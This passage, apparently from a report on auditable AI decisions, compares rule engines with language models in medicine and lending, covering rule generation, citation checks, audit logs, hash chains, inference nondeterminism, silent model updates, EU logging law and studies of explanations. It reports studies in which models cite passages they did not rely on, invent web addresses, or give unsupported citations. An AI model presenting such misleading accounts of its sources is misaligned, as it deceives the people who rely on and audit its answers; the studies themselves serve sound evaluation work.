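On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of cases based on clinical guidelines, MedDEx scored 96.29% for agreement with the reference conclusions when it used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model alone scored 83.17%. On MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice benchmark, the gain was less than one point, from 68.77% to 69.70%. Lu and colleagues explain that the rules can leave several options open on MedGUIDE, so the model still has to choose among them.

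The design of MEGA-CDP probably overstates how well the rules perform. To build it, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*) had GPT-5.2 turn each guideline into a decision tree and then write a patient case for each path through the tree. MedDEx runs rules compiled from those same trees, and every case contains all the facts the rules need, so MedDEx will almost always reach the reference conclusion if it reads the case correctly.

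MedDEx is much less accurate on real records. On LungCURE, which uses the records of lung cancer patients, it got the exact stage right in 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. The same models without rules were right in 0.1% to 3.4%. With one of the models, on English records, MedDEx got T right 52% of the time, N 71% and M 67%. If these errors were independent, all three would be right in about 25% of cases, close to the 26.9% that Lu and colleagues measured. The stage calculator always applies the same thresholds to the same evidence, so most of the errors probably come from the evidence the model extracted. Some could come from the rules, which no independent clinicians have validated.

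The decision step performed better. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues used the rules and a language model separately to choose a treatment scenario from the same patient data, including the correct stage. The rules matched the scenario in the treating doctor's plan 79.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the model with the best of several prompts. Prompting the model to reason step by step didn't help.

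A wrong stage often still led to the right treatment. When the researchers removed the stage calculator, the share of correct stages fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement with the doctors' plans fell by only 1.3 points. A hospital that audited only the final plans would miss most of these mistakes, which are visible in the intermediate record.

Some of the values also contain judgements. On the two guideline benchmarks, the model decides whether each clinical condition holds, so the answer to a difficult question, such as whether a patient is fit for surgery, could appear in the trace as a plain "yes". *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes software that makes such readings easier to check by storing each one as a receipt, along with a fingerprint of the source document and the results of checks such as whether a quoted phrase occurs there. A rule then accepts or rejects the proposed fact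 and records why. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a misreading in which the model correctly quotes "one of two nodes positive" and then records that the nodes are clear.

### Whether stronger models still need the rules

Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights for reading the records, and used two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only to help write the rules. Stronger models would probably read the records more accurately. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted one laboratory finding from clinical notes with 87.0% accuracy, which rose to 92.7% after rounds of self-checking. Even then, a stage that depended on three such findings would have all three right only about 80% of the time if the errors were independent.

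Chen and colleagues tested larger models without a rule engine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right outcome in 75.4% of MEGA-CDP cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.1% and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%. Qwen3-8B scored 60.9% on the same measure. Lu and colleagues used a different measure, so these figures are not directly comparable with MedDEx's 96.29%. When the models had to obtain the facts by asking questions one at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell to 45.4%.

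In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested the decision step alone by giving models the rules and the facts in structured form. The test problems contain exceptions to exceptions. In one insurance policy, the insurer doesn't pay for damage that builders cause in order to reach a defective part. It does pay if the project is worth at least £100 million, unless the defect is in the design. At £500 million or more, the insurer pays even if the defect is in the design. It therefore pays nothing for this damage on a £200 million project with a design defect, but would pay if the project were worth £500 million.

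GPT-5.4 got the £500 million case wrong in March 2026 but right in April, under the same model name and with no announced change. On a set of 68 problems about an invented law, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61 correct answers to 67 over the same month, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each got all 68 right.

Simpson and colleagues' rule engine also got everything right, but the benchmark uses the engine's rules as the answer key, and their company makes the engine. By April, the best models matched it on these problems, so accuracy was no longer much of a reason to prefer the engine for them. Repeatability is a better reason, because an auditor who reruns last year's rules on the same facts gets the same decision. A language model may not give the same answer a year later, since its vendor can change it without telling anyone.

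Frontier models don't always match the accuracy of explicit rules, either. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the code for a database's rules and asked which of 100 database states the rules allowed. The model recognised none of the 50 legal states, and its overall accuracy was 50%, so it must have called every state illegal. Checks compiled from the same rules made no mistakes.

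### Rules that a language model writes

A rule engine guarantees only that it applies its rules correctly. Simpson and colleagues point out that errors can still arise when software retrieves the source text and when a language model turns that text into rules.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) studied that second step with Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model. The model converted British cancer guidelines into a logic program by first listing the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then the rules. One rule recommends considering an urgent CT scan for anyone aged 60 or over with weight loss and at least one of seven other symptoms. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original guideline and judged most of the rules correct. The most common mistake was a missing detail, such as the word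 "urgent". If a rule omitted that word, the program's trace would still be valid, but the scan it recommended might come too late.

A language model extracted facts from 20 invented patient descriptions, and a logic solver applied the rules. The system had an F1 score of 82.5%, which combines the share of its recommendations that were right with the share of the right recommendations that it found. This is one of the few tests of the whole process with a frontier model, but it is small.

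Guidelines don't exist for every prediction, so Xu and colleagues build their rule programs from data. The language model receives statistics on each variable along with its own suggested thresholds, and writes a reason beside each branch of the program. The software then gives it examples that the program got wrong, including cases that the latest edit broke, and the model makes another small change. The software keeps every valid version and selects the one that does best on separate validation data. The selected program runs without the language model.

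In one example, the first version caught about 95% of the positive cases but correctly ruled out only about 15% of the negative ones. The software chose the tenth version, which was more balanced. An auditor can compare any two versions, see which threshold changed and read the reason given at the time. But the software checks only that the code is valid, not that the medical reason is true. The written reason has no effect on the program's output, just as the justifications that Wallis and Shortliffe attached to their rules had none.

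Readable code can still predict badly. The rules GPT-5.5 wrote for predicting depression from blood measurements had the highest F1 of any model's rules, 0.664. But a program that flagged everyone would have scored 0.667, because half the people in the test set had depression. GPT-5.5's rules correctly classified only 19% of the people without depression. The best rules for a critical-care dataset had a higher F1, 0.731. As with the CORELS rule list, finding such a problem requires results from many patients.

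### Explanations from recorded facts only

Wording the result, the last step in the division of labour, can also introduce errors. Lu and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for the same computed cancer stages. For reasoning, a language-model judge gave 70.8 out of 100 to explanations based on the rule that had set each part of the stage, and 46.5 to the model's own explanations.

Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, remove the model from this step entirely. Their engine takes results from an existing program that compares patients with a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts about diseases. It turns these results into labelled facts and applies rules such as:

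`not measured ∧ critical for this disease ⇒ critical evidence missing`

`critical evidence missing ∧ test on the approved list ⇒ recommend the test`

Every conclusion goes into the record with its premises, the name of the rule and a reason, and fixed code writes the report from that record. The engine can't recommend a test that isn't on the approved list.

The engine also distinguishes between findings that a simpler system might record only as "missing". For patient 152, signs of thickened blood fully matched the pattern for dengue fever. The patient's white-cell count didn't match the pattern, but the engine still recorded it as measured. Nobody had done the NS1 test, which detects a dengue protein. Only a missing measurement like this one could justify recommending a test.

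To see whether these distinctions mattered, the researchers reran 90 patient–disease combinations, treating partial or non-matching evidence as missing. The recommendations changed in 20 of them. In 10 dengue cases, the engine dropped an urgent review for warning signs and recommended rest and fluids instead. An error in how a system labels its facts can therefore cause harm even if every rule works correctly.

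A separate checking program found all 450 errors the researchers had planted in the records, such as invented rule names, and accepted all 90 unaltered records. But it was built to look for these kinds of errors and can't check whether a medical rule is true. Das and colleagues use "proof" to mean a record that someone can inspect, not a mathematical proof. Some steps list at most eight pieces of evidence. They plan to use a language model to reword the reports but haven't yet tested whether the reworded reports would match the recorded facts.

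### Answers that cite a source

Many questions aren't covered by a rule set. A language model can cite documents when answering these, but models often don't do so on their own. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. Every model correctly answered at least 97.5% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines. Given real laboratory reports, the models earned on average 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information, but only 16.5% of the points for stating the rule that applied and naming a source for it.

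In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them, usually numbered, to the model's input. The model writes an answer with markers such as "(2)" that point to the passages. Like written reasoning, these markers are text that the model generates, not a record of where the answer came from.

The usual test of a citation is whether the cited passage supports the claim. Either people or another model read the two together and judge whether the claim follows. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it backed up the specific claim. Five of the models scored as follows:

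| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Even the best model's citations failed to support the claim almost a quarter of the time, although nearly every link led to a relevant page. More searching made unsupported claims more common. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

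These figures may be too harsh because the language model used as the judge counted uncertain cases as failures, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on an earlier benchmark, and that the best system on another scored 65% for citation quality. It also reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are made up. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, so an organisation would need to measure the error rate of the system it uses.

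### Sources that support an answer without causing it

A model can cite a passage that fully supports its answer even if it would have given the same answer without that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the model also relied on the document. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

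Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test whether a model's answer comes from the retrieved passages by editing those passages. If the passages say that a bridge opened in 1982, for example, the researchers change the year to 1957 throughout and ask the question again. A model that answers 1957 has used the passages, and one that still answers 1982 has relied on what it learned in training. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of their answers from memory, about as often as when they had used the passages.

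The rate depends partly on which false dates the test uses. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off, perhaps because a larger error makes the passage less plausible. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model gave the date in the passage, added the date it had learned in training and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

*ProvenAI* (2026) uses a simpler test, removing a source and checking whether the answer changes. This measures the source's influence separately from whether the citation is right. The test has the same weakness as removing one clinical finding at a time, because another passage or the model's memory may supply the same fact. Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages one at a time was a poor guide to whether an answer came from the passages or from memory. Given one answer of each kind, the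 method would tell which was which only 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with the models they came from and found no measurable change in citation faithfulness. The training did not reward the agents for citing the passages they had used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers need to look inside a model to establish faithfulness, because its text can be identical whether it used the document or its memory.

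This difference may not matter to a doctor who only wants to confirm a dose, but it matters more when a document changes. If a hospital lowers the dose in its guideline and the model answers from memory, it may recommend the old dose and cite the new guideline. An automatic support check may miss the contradiction. The standard checkers that Abbas and colleagues tried did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. For one model, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the passages they cited, yet a checker rated them as better supported, on average, than answers drawn from the passages. In a rule-based system, the hospital would change the dose in the rule, and every later recommendation that used the rule would change with it.

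## Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

After a hospital changes the dose in a rule, anyone reviewing earlier recommendations needs the old rule and the date of the change. Without them, a reviewer could apply the new rule to a recommendation made under the old one and wrongly call it an error.

There is more to keep track of with a language model than with a rule-based system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running that day, what instructions and settings it had, which customers could use it and who had approved their access.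 In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

### What to store

Here are two invented records for the refused loan applicant. A rule engine made the recommendation in one, and a language-model assistant made it in the other.

| | Rule engine | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Income 30 (payslip); debt 15 and 2 missed payments (credit bureau) | The same, plus the letters and bank statements the model read |
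| Version | Rules 12, engine 4.1 | Exact model version, not just the product name |
| Instructions | None beyond the rules | Lender's standing instructions, version 8; officer's question |
| Retrieved documents | None | Two passages of lending policy, as they read that day |
| Tool calls | Query to the credit bureau and its reply | The same, plus each calculation the model requested |
| Settings | None | Temperature, random seed, length limit, safety filters |
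| Output | "Refuse", with the two-step trace | Full text of the recommendation |
| Human action | Officer confirmed after 4 minutes | Officer rewrote one sentence, then confirmed |

Both records need to include the credit bureau's reply itself, because the bureau may correct its file a week later. The lending policy may also change, so the passages the assistant retrieved need to be saved too, rather than just a link to the current policy.

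The last row matters because the software only recommends. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, an assistant drafts doctors' notes, and a hospital later finds that some patients' follow-up care was delayed. The investigators want to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. A lender whose loan officers confirm every refusal within seconds has a similar problem, which would not be visible in the model's output.

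Ojewale and colleagues also want approvals and exceptions in the same record, each with a name, a reason and a scope. This would partly meet Kroll's demand that someone be able to find out who set the income limit at 35 and on what evidence, provided that people enter real reasons.

Kroll's other condition was that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. A common technique relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and changing a single character of the data changes the code. Each entry in the log stores a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

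`hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))`

In a hash-chained log, if someone changes 2 missed payments to 3 in entry 40, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash breaks entry 41, and so on. A lender that controls the whole log could still recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, so the method works best if an outsider holds a copy of a later hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services for this. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

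### Following data across organisations

An investigator often also needs to know what came from what. W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes this with three kinds of thing. Entities are things such as documents, datasets or decisions. Activities are events that use or produce entities, and agents are the people, organisations or software responsible. Part of the refused loan would look like this:

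`wasDerivedFrom(credit_report, payment_file)`

`used(loan_check, credit_report)`

`wasGeneratedBy(refusal, loan_check)`

`wasAssociatedWith(loan_check, loan_officer)`

`actedOnBehalfOf(loan_officer, lender)`

These links lead back from the refusal through the loan check and the credit report to the bank's payment file. They also lead forward from the payment file to every decision that relied on it, so if the bank discovers that it recorded a payment wrongly, they show who else needs to be told.

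Records usually stop where data passes from one organisation to another. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose in *Decision Provenance* that records should cover the whole chain, from the inputs to a decision to its later effects. The records would also include the conditions attached to data, for example that a customer agreed to its use for credit checks but not for advertising. A lender's software could then refuse data that arrived without the right permission or from a source known to be unreliable. After a harmful decision, the same records would help identify which organisation was responsible and could clear the others.

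Reconstructing a decision depends on every organisation in the chain keeping compatible records and letting others see them. An audit by Bekavac and Mayer (2026) illustrates what happens when one of them withholds something. The social media company X has published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced each choice in the finished timeline back to whatever produced it. At 13 points the trail ended at a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Even a visible number could be misleading. The code reduces the weight of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by a factor of 0.75, but X can override that value in operation.

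### Replaying a decision

A rule engine's decision is easy to replay. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the software safety standards of Britain's National Health Service were written for systems like this, where the same input always yields the same output. An auditor only has to check that the old version of the rules still exists and that nothing in it depends on today's date.

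A hosted language model, which runs on a vendor's servers, is much harder to replay, partly because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The lender can store the seed that started the random draws, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control the small numerical differences between runs.

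Those differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

`(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0`

`0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1`

In the first line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small relative to 10²⁰. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted models to this effect. Servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer a lender receives can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

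The lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". That difference is harmless, but every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts diverge further. In a loan assessment, the two nearly tied options could be "refuse" and "refer to a manager".

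Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a very small model. Moving from single requests to batches of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%. In all 62, the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. A long answer contains many choices, and in a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. One model gave numerical differences for texts of 256 tokens but none for texts of 512, so a lender that tested only the longer length would wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable.

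Servers can also change a model's output, even without batching, by reusing stored work. To save time, they keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. With this reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token. With it turned on, the output of a model with 7 billion weights differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of multi-step tasks. The figure was 82.5% when the weights were compressed to four bits each, as people often do to run models on cheaper machines. The server behaved predictably once the researchers restored its stored results, but even a customer's complete log of requests would not contain those results.

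On mathematics problems in the same study, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A lender that monitors only its error rate would miss such changes, even though an applicant might get a different decision.

Thinking Machines Lab made a model's output repeatable by rewriting the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A lender that runs an open model on its own machines can choose to accept the slowdown, but for a hosted model that decision is up to the vendor.

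If a model's run cannot be replayed exactly, the stored output is the only proof of what the model wrote. A lender that can still get the same model can rerun the case a hundred times to check whether the original answer was typical. If the model recommended refusal, that answer was typical if 98 of the reruns also recommend it, but close to chance if only 55 do.

### Models that change behind the same name

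A model can change while its name stays the same, as may have happened to GPT-5.4 in the insurance test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about such changes:

| Practice | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Document a version that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Publish which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
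| Name the exact version tested in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders verify that the model in service is the one evaluated | 0 |

The name "deepseek-chat" referred to successive models over ten releases in nineteen months. The vendor, DeepSeek, listed these in its release notes, so a lender that had stored the date of a decision could work out which release it had used. The date is not enough when a vendor changes a safety filter, hidden instructions or request routing without announcing it.

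Using a fixed model version helps an auditor reconstruct a decision only until the vendor retires that version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. An auditor may also hesitate to run hundreds of test requests, because six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

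One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the services, and a co-author checked the evidence. The companies may keep much better records internally. One company in the study, Replicate, does give outsiders better evidence. It hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can confirm that a model is identical to the one used earlier.

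A hash is better evidence than a version number, because someone can reuse the label "version 12" for different contents. In August 2026, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models and agents. By default, none recorded a hash of the whole configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, retrieval and other settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for models and agents recorded version numbers by default.

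Those version numbers can stay the same when the system changes. Google's Vertex AI stores only the addresses of some files, so their contents could change. On Vercel, a customer's routing rules can switch the model without creating a new version. OpenAI had scheduled its version records for instructions and agents to shut down on 30 November 2026, leaving customers to keep their own.

One independent researcher did the survey from documentation, and a platform may record more than its manual describes. Azarang had every item graded twice, with the first grades hidden during the second round. The full-hash grades differed between rounds for four of the 27 model and agent platforms, and Azarang chose the stricter reading for those. A single platform that the survey missed would disprove "none", but would hardly change the advice for a lender, which is to hash its own instructions, tools and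 documents, though it can't hash a vendor's weights.

### A complete record without a reason

Suppose the lender has kept everything and can replay the assistant's refusal word for word. The replay confirms that the record is sound but doesn't explain the refusal. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. Even with a perfect log of the assistant, the lender might still not know whether the missed payments or the postcode caused the refusal.

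The log provides a starting point for tests that change one fact or passage and run the assistant again. Without the original inputs, instructions and version, these tests would examine a different system.

### The logging duty in Article 12

The EU's AI Act requires logging in "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit assessment and recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after its release, and monitoring its use by the organisation that deploys it.

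The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit, employment and similar systems. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date for AI in products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028. A program that only applies two fixed rules may fall outside the duty, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs.

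Article 12 doesn't specify most of what a log must contain. It sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include when the system was used, which database it searched, which data matched and who verified the result. Lenders have no such list. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Act suggests a need to prove which version of a model was running, but doesn't define how to do so. A technical standard may settle some of these details, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points to ISO/IEC 24970 for operational logs.

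A lender could record "10:14, request received; 10:15, response sent" for every application and arguably meet part of its duty under Article 12. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a log can satisfy the letter of that article and still be useless for human oversight, which a separate article requires. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when a system is made of several AI agents, no single log captures the whole decision.

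The Act's time limits for keeping records can also make a decision hard to reconstruct. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. If an applicant is refused in January and complains in September, the lender might still be able to describe its system in detail but no longer have the record of the decision. Other laws, including those on financial services, may require logs to be kept for longer.

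Many companies also lack the information they would need. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for it, but much of the technical evidence belongs to the model's vendor. Duties to explain a decision to the person affected are separate from logging.

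### What the records cost

The assistant's record is far more intrusive than the rule engine's because it contains bank statements and letters, which may mention, for example, that the applicant missed both payments while in hospital. European data protection law limits how much personal data an organisation may keep and for how long. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with the full text in a separate store that fewer people can open. This protects applicants, but the lender can't replay a decision if it has deleted a bank statement the decision relied on, because a hash can confirm that a statement is the original but can't recreate it.

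The records also contain the loan officer's edits and response times, so they could be used to monitor the officer. Ojewale and colleagues say that logs should not become an excuse for monitoring staff and should also record who consults them.

Searching the records is harder than storing them. An assistant that handled 10,000 applications a day and logged 20 events for each would produce 73 million entries a year. An organisation can save space by storing each set of instructions once and referring to it by its hash, but it still needs software that can find one applicant's case or detect a sudden change in the number of refusals.

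Vendors withhold the text of a model's reasoning, and they may also regard their training data and hidden instructions as trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a vendor publish a signed reference to an entry in its private log, along with the model version and a hash. An auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and has not changed, but could read it only with the vendor's consent or a legal order.

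## Whether explanations help the people who use them

Logs and version records are mainly for investigators, who may arrive months after a decision. The person making the decision sees something shorter, such as a rule trace, a heatmap, a paragraph of reasoning or a citation. Researchers have been testing whether these help since the time of expert systems, and the answer depends largely on how they define help.

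Researchers have mostly measured four outcomes. The first is trust, an attitude usually measured with a questionnaire. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates it from reliance, which is what people do with advice. The second is understanding, which means that people can say what a system bases its output on, or predict what it will do next. The third is joint accuracy, the share of decisions a person gets right with the system's help. The fourth is whether people reject wrong advice. Its opposite is over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations they accept.

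An explanation can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 70 of 100 applications correctly, and the system judges 80 correctly. If the system's explanations persuade the officer to accept every recommendation, joint accuracy rises by ten points and trust has probably risen too. But the officer also accepts all 20 wrong recommendations and may understand nothing about the system. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that this makes many positive results hard to interpret. When the system is more accurate than its users, an explanation that only encourages blind trust will still improve their decisions.

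### What doctors and auditors wanted from expert systems

MYCIN's developers wanted explanations for understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. They argued that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice, so doctors must understand the advice and sometimes need persuading that it is appropriate. Such persuasion is a problem, however, when the advice is wrong.

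Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about what a computer consultant should be able to do. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local physicians who had returned a mailed questionnaire, 41% of those who received it. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). The system's ability to explain its decisions had the highest average rating, 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time (1.14). "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" averaged −0.45.

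Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was accurate. Their survey doesn't quite show this, because nearly half the physicians had no experience with computers, so many were rating a product they could only imagine. Also, a physician who doesn't demand that a system never err may still care more about accuracy than about explanations when choosing between two real systems.

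In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered traces, justifications and accounts of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This fits Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's traces left out the support for its rules.

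The experiment had a small sample of twenty auditors, and it measured how much they came to believe the advice, not whether they were right to believe it. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, matter a lot and are hard to verify. In those fields, a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion could also do the most damage, because the error is unlikely to be discovered soon.

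### More trust, but little extra accuracy

Work on machine learning has mostly confirmed that explanations raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Haas and colleagues ran a final survey at the car manufacturer that uses a model for goodwill payments. The 23 respondents typically agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and would lead them to follow the model's suggestion. The survey did not measure whether their decisions improved, and Haas and colleagues warn that more trust could lead to over-reliance.

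Studies that do measure accuracy tend to find that the advice helps and the explanation adds little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw an AI system's diagnoses. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not detectably improve their accuracy further. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI prediction. Adding a map of which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction raised this to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

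Explanations can improve understanding, though. In another experiment from the same review, researchers randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. LIME also helped the students in the wolf experiment see what the classifier was using. But even a neurosurgeon who understands what a model is using still has to decide what a particular scan shows.

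*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) is a meta-analysis of such experiments. People did better with explained advice than with no support, but the explanations added little beyond the advice itself. Studies at higher risk of bias also reported larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. That is a serious concern in medical imaging, where the review rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations.

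### Biased advice with the bias in plain view

When most of the advice is good, average results reveal little about how people handle bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing clinicians advice from deliberately biased models.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They first assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed three patients with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations,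 which highlighted areas of the X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice hurt clinicians' performance much more than good advice helped it, and most of the harm remained when they saw explanations. The explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of it or made it slightly worse.

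According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained one of the biased models to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. For a patient who did not have pneumonia, the model's explanation highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though it is a disease of the lungs.

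A clinician can see in a second that a heatmap highlights the wrong areas. But to benefit, they have to realise that this makes the prediction worthless, put the prediction out of mind and then diagnose the patient unaided, because the heatmap doesn't help with the diagnosis itself.

### When an explanation is cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did reduce over-reliance under some conditions. They paid online participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit it suggested. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

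In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). On 50 by 50 mazes, it clearly reduced over-reliance, and people found the right exit more often. Checking whether the highlighted route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size alone. On a small maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can check the route.

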